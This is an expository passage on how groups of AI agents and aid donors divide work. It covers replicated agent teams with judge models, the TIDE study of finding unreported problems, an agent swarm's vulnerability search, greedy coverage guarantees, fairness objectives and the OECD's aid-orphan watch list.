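Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026) examined deliberate replication of agent teams in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Several replicas of a team attempted the same research task with different strategies, and a judge model chose among the answers that finished first. The table gives results for medium-difficulty tasks from the GAIA test set.

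| Model | Replicas | Final answer correct | At least one replica correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 1 | 29% | 29% | 57,000 |
| Qwen-Plus | 3 | 32% | 44% | 79,000 |
| Qwen-Plus | 5 | 37% | 47% | 99,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1 | 33% | 33% | 24,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3 | 39% | 44% | 74,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 41% | 50% | 110,000 |

Replication improved accuracy, but by less than it could have. With five Qwen-Plus replicas, picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have added another 10 percentage points. Correlated failures limited the gain more. If each replica had independently had a 29% chance of being correct, at least one of just three would have been correct 64% of the time.

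The choice of judge matters a lot. When Xu and colleagues gave different judge models the same candidate answers, the judges were 66% to 78% as accurate as perfect selection would have been. At the lower rate, a 44% chance that at least one replica is right becomes a 29% chance of a correct final answer, which is no better than using a single Qwen-Plus replica.

Dividing the work within each replica more aggressively also removed the benefit. Five Qwen-Plus replicas then scored 25%, compared with 28% for one.

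Xu and colleagues sorted 104 failed cases by cause. They attributed 64 to errors in reasoning or calculation, 24 to failures to find information, 11 to early mistakes that spread to later steps, and 5 to redundant execution, in which parallel branches produced overlapping results without adding evidence. Those 5 cases don't measure how much replicated work was wasted. If every replica made the same calculation error, the case would presumably count as a reasoning failure, and the analysis leaves out successful runs in which the extra replicas contributed nothing.

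### Comparing the backup with an unserved need

A second helper is worth sending to a need if it would add more there than at the best unserved need. In the Gemini test, going from one replica to three raised accuracy from 33% to 39%, or 3 percentage points for each extra replica. An extra replica would have had a 33% chance of success on a new task of similar difficulty. Adding it to the first task was therefore better only if the new task was worth less than about 9% as much. Perfect selection would have raised that threshold to about 17%.

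By this estimate, agents like these should usually take a new task if there is one. A second helper makes more sense when every need already has a helper, or when one need is far more important than the rest. It can be worth more if it uses a different method or model, or if its success is easy to verify.

A strict claim system would block even a worthwhile backup, so it needs a way to open a second place on a task. Difference rewards can allow for backups without a special rule. If two helpers are at A, each earns 10 when it succeeds and the other fails, and nothing otherwise. With independent 50% chances, each averages 2.5, which makes A a better choice than D, where a helper would average 2. If the two helpers fail together often enough, the average at A falls below 2 and D becomes the better choice. The helpers may need many rounds to learn this, because a backup earns a reward only when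 the other helper fails.

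## Needs that no helper notices

A helper can weigh a backup place at A against an unserved need elsewhere only if it knows the other need exists. Needs go unserved for three reasons. The helpers may not notice a need. They may notice it but work towards a G that leaves it out or gives it too little weight. Or they may value it correctly but go to a bigger need instead, as when equal shares leave D unserved. Difference rewards and auctions help only in the third case.

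Suppose the four-need example has another need, F, worth 8, and no helper knows about it. With one helper at each of A, B, C and D, the helper at D earns 4. By moving to F it would earn 8 and raise G from 25 to 29, but it never considers the move because it doesn't know about F. An auction can't help either, because nobody announces F.

Suppose the helpers do notice F, but the designer's formula for G gives it a value of 3 instead of 8. The difference reward for serving F is then 3, so the helper at D stays where it is. Bids that use the same formula also leave F without a helper. G is 25, the highest value the formula allows with four helpers, so the mistake doesn't show in the score.

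Adding a helper is a rough way to test which problem a group has. Under difference rewards, a fifth helper would serve F even if F were worth only 3, because every other need already has a helper. But the fifth helper would never serve F if no helper had noticed F. So if a need stays unserved while helpers are idle, probably either they haven't noticed it or G leaves it out.

### Problems that nobody has reported

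Unnoticed needs are hard to count because nobody has recorded them. *TIDE* (2026) gets around this by giving language models material in which the researchers already know the problems. One setting used 30 constructed digital workspaces, each with 88 to 113 documents, emails and calendar entries. Each workspace had four to six problems, 150 in all, and the evidence for a problem was usually spread over several items. In one workspace, the software for tracking volunteers counted some of them twice, the fix was waiting for a security approval, and a manager was about to present the inflated figures. The other setting used code from 11 open-source projects, with 146 bugs that real users had reported.

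The agents received all the material but no request about a particular problem. They had to find the problems, point to the evidence and propose a remedy. The experiment compared three main approaches:

- One agent listed the problems in a single pass.
- Several agents worked in parallel without seeing one another's findings, ten in each workspace and three in each code repository.
- In the TIDE system, one agent worked in up to ten or three rounds and saw in each round what it had already found. It also had templates, which are short descriptions of common kinds of problem, such as conflicting copies of a file holding up a sign-off.

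A judge model scored how well the best-matching answer described each hidden problem. The table gives GPT-5 mini's average score, out of 100, over all the problems.

| Approach | Workspaces | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47.9 | 11.2 |
| Parallel agents | 27.2 | 10.2 |
| Parallel agents, duplicates merged | 26.6 | 10.2 |
| Parallel agents, asked for less obvious problems | 33.6 | 9.0 |
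| Rounds without templates | 65.9 | 10.6 |
| Rounds with templates (TIDE) | 67.6 | 17.3 |

In the workspaces, ten parallel agents did much worse than one agent, although they cost more than nine times as much. From the second agent onwards, they mostly reported what another agent had already found. TIDE cost the same as the parallel agents, about $0.44 per workspace, and kept finding new problems.

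Merging duplicates didn't help, because it removes repeats without adding the problems that every agent missed. Asking every agent after the first to look for problems the others would probably miss raised the workspace score by about six points, but the score stayed well below a single agent's. In the repositories, the same instruction lowered the score. The instruction doesn't include what the other agents have found.

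*TIDE* reports that even ten parallel agents running GPT-5 mini in the workspaces had a lower F1 score than two rounds of TIDE. F1 combines coverage with precision, the share of answers that match a real problem.

The comparison between ten agents and one depends partly on how the researchers pooled the ten agents' answers, which *TIDE* doesn't specify. Under the workspace instructions, each call should return exactly one problem, so each parallel agent probably named one, while the single agent could list several. That would explain how ten agents could find fewer problems than one agent. But ten answers could still have covered every problem in a workspace. If ten agents had each picked one of five problems at random, together they would have found 89% of the problems on average.

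The pooling also seems to have merged repeated answers. Repeats earn no credit under F1, so ten separate answers covering only about two problems could have scored at most 29 for finding the right evidence. The parallel agents scored 45. If the merging discarded any correct answers, their true coverage was higher than the table shows.

The disadvantage of working in parallel also varied between models. The next table shows how many points each approach gained or lost compared with a single agent, averaged over six measures that cover finding the evidence, describing the problem and proposing a remedy.

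| Model | Parallel agents, workspaces | TIDE, workspaces | Parallel agents, repositories | TIDE, repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −15.9 | +20.0 | −0.1 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.4 | +21.9 | +0.9 | +8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.3 | +20.4 | −2.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | +3.1 | +17.2 | +0.7 | +4.2 |

With both settings combined, parallel agents did better than a single agent with Claude and Qwen, but not with GPT-5 mini or Gemini. These results therefore do not show that parallel search is generally worse than a single pass. TIDE did better than both with every model.

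TIDE's advantage had different sources in the two settings. In the workspaces, rounds without templates achieved nearly the whole gain, so knowing what had already been found mattered most. In the repositories, GPT-5 mini with rounds alone described the bugs slightly worse than one agent did, and the gain came from adding templates. An agent can use a list of earlier findings to avoid searching the same places again, but it may also need some idea of what an unnoticed problem looks like. Even with both rounds and templates, TIDE scored only 17.3 in the repositories, so most of the bugs remained unfound or poorly described.

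### Looking outside the assigned area

A group can share its findings through a forum instead of passing a list from one round to the next. Anthropic tried this in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The 45 agents in its swarm had the same instructions and could choose where to look. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned its own section of the projects' core directories.

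With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But roughly half of the swarm's flaws lay outside the core directories, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. Inside those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

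Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from where it could search. Assigning each agent a separate section avoids duplicated effort, but then no agent looks for flaws outside those sections, so whoever assigns them has to know where the needs might be.

The swarm missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even though it used about four times as many tokens. A second search with a different method was therefore worthwhile.

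The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both searches missed. The swarm found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. It found about 133 flaws in the core directories, so if those were also 57% of the total, the directories contained about 233. The two searches together found 142, which leaves about 90 that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many reappear in the next. The true number of missed flaws is probably higher, because both searches are more likely to find conspicuous flaws.

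Anthropic didn't report results for a swarm without a forum, or for independent agents that could search anywhere, so we can't separate the benefit of communication from that of a wider search. The agents did use their freedom to specialise in particular kinds of flaw and build their own tools. The model mattered too, since a swarm running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

A forum helps only if agents pass on what they alone have noticed. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but facts that only one agent knew showed that the other was better. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. An agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A helper may likewise notice a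 neglected need but not mention it, or drop it once the others agree on something else.

### Serving what adds the most

Once the helpers know about the needs, a simple way to spread out is to choose in turn. Each helper takes the option that adds most to G, given what the others have already taken. This method is called *greedy coverage*. In the four-need example, the helpers take A, B, C and D in that order, and G reaches 25.

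Greedy coverage can miss needs when one option serves several of them. Suppose two agents can each read one of three folders, and there are four problems of almost equal importance to find. The first folder reveals problems 1 and 2, and the second reveals 3 and 4. The third is a summary that reveals 1 and 3, which are slightly more important than the others. The first agent reads the summary because it has the most value. Whichever folder the second agent then reads adds only one new problem, so they find three of the four. Reading the other two folders would have revealed all four.

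This is about the worst greedy coverage can do with two choices, since it always reaches at least 75% of the best possible total. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved the general guarantee in 1978. It needs only the first of Vetta's three conditions, that extra help never lowers G and never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one.

Suppose the best set of k options would give a total of V*, and the choices so far have given V. Adding all k of the best options now would bring the total to at least V*, so together they would add at least V* − V. At least one of them must add 1/k of that amount on its own, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each choice therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k choices, the gap is at most

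(1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> × V*.

This is 25% of V* for two choices and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows, so greedy coverage achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. This guarantee assumes any helper can take any option. When helpers have different abilities, greedy choice guarantees only half of the best total, the same as the highest-bid-first rule.

A coordinator can't use greedy coverage to choose a need that nobody has noticed, but could use it to decide where to look for one. It could treat unexplored directories as options and estimate how many new flaws a search of each would reveal. Every flaw already found in a well-searched directory would then lower the estimated value of searching there again. The guarantee would hold only if those estimates were right, and a coordinator that underestimates an unfamiliar directory will keep leaving it until last.

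### Protecting the worst-served

A designer who worries that some people will always lose out to others can change G. Suppose helpers have twelve hours to divide between two people. An hour spent on the first person gives 3 units of benefit, and an hour spent on the second gives 1, perhaps because the second lives far away. The table shows the best division under four versions of G.

| What G measures | Hours for each person | Benefit to each person | Total benefit | Loss of total |
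|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the benefits | 12 and 0 | 36 and 0 | 36 | – |
| Sum of their square roots | 9 and 3 | 27 and 3 | 30 | 17% |
| Product of the benefits | 6 and 6 | 18 and 6 | 24 | 33% |
| Benefit to the worse-off person | 3 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 18 | 50% |

Maximizing the plain sum of benefits leaves the second person with nothing. Maximizing the sum of their square roots makes each extra unit count for less the more a person already has, so the second person gets some help even though it produces less there. Maximizing only the worse-off person's benefit makes the two equal but halves the total. We can't calculate how much total benefit is worth giving up, because that is a judgment about fairness.

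When needs can't be divided, a group of helpers can still give each one a chance of being served. With three helpers and the four needs, always serving A, B and C gives a G of 21 but always neglects D. If the helpers leave out a different need each time, they serve each need three times in four, and G averages 18.75. Protecting D this way lowers G by about 11%.

Protection reduces the expected G less when the helpers are reliable. In the earlier backup example, giving each need one helper doesn't reduce the expected G if helpers succeed 90% of the time, but reduces it by about 4% if they succeed half the time and by about 27% if they succeed 10% of the time.

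Difference rewards are aligned with any version of G, but some versions give helpers little guidance. If G measures only the worst-off person's benefit and two people have nothing, a helper who serves one of them leaves the minimum at zero and gets no reward. Greedy coverage has the same problem, since no single choice appears to add anything. Square roots avoid this because any help to someone with nothing raises G, and they preserve the diminishing returns that the 63% guarantee requires.

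None of these objectives protects someone who is missing from the calculation. A person whom nobody has listed can't count as the worst-off.

### Countries that aid donors neglect

To protect the worst-served, a group also has to agree on who they are. Governments that give foreign aid have had trouble with this. Some poor countries attract many donors, while others, which development researchers call *aid orphans*, attract few. In *Forgotten or unpromising?*, a study for the German Development Institute, Pietschmann found no agreed definition of an aid orphan. Researchers had compared actual aid with different ideas of how it should be distributed, and their lists of orphans often contradicted each other.

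The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects statistics on aid, responded with a watch list based on four benchmarks. A country falls below a benchmark if the aid it receives is less than the benchmark amount by at least 1% of the country's GDP. The table shows how many countries fell below each benchmark, using aid figures for 2011.

| Benchmark | Main considerations | Countries below it |
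|---|---|---|
| Equal aid per person | Population | 18 |
| A United Nations Development Programme formula | Population and poverty | 17 |
| "Poverty-efficient" aid | Population, poverty and quality of institutions | 16 |
| A World Bank formula | The same, with great weight on institutions | 9 |

Thirty-one countries fell below at least one benchmark, but only Madagascar and Malawi fell below all four. Whether most of the others count as neglected depends on how much weight G gives to need relative to the likely results of aid. Bangladesh had many donors, but it was on the list because the $2.2 billion it received was little for such a large population. Many donors thought including it stretched the idea of an aid orphan too far.

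The list is based on work that 48 participants discussed at a workshop in October 2010. According to the OECD's *DAC Technical Workshop on Global Aid Allocation Patterns* (2011), they wanted several benchmarks because they disagreed about which one was right. A country that fell below three or more of them would get a closer look, but not automatically more money, since it might be unable to use more aid well. According to the same record, "hardly any donor takes account of what others are doing."

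Some evidence suggests that donors tend to add aid where other donors add it, rather than filling the gaps others leave. *Darlings and Orphans* examined aid to 51 countries from 1988 to 2013. When all the other donors increased their aid to a country by 1%, a given donor increased its own by about 0.46%. Favoured countries drove this effect, which is consistent with donors following one another to the same places. An earlier version of the analysis, which Pietschmann cites, put the increase at about 0.3%, but found the effect particularly strong for neglected countries.

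Better information about other donors' plans could reduce accidental overlap, but donors also choose countries for political, commercial and historical reasons. Pietschmann cites an estimate that colonial history, geopolitical ties and similar factors account for roughly half of the predicted value of aid. A donor with such aims may know that a country is neglected and still choose to fund another.

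In 2011, donors promised to agree by the end of 2012 on principles for helping countries that received too little. Pietschmann found that they had not done so, and that few donors seemed to know about the watch list. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near term* reports that total aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, its largest drop ever, and projects a further 6.9% fall in 2026. It also projects that the poorest countries will be hit disproportionately, with direct aid from donor governments to the least developed countries falling by another 10.9%. Better coordination could direct more of the remaining money to neglected countries, but it can't replace the aid that donors have withdrawn.
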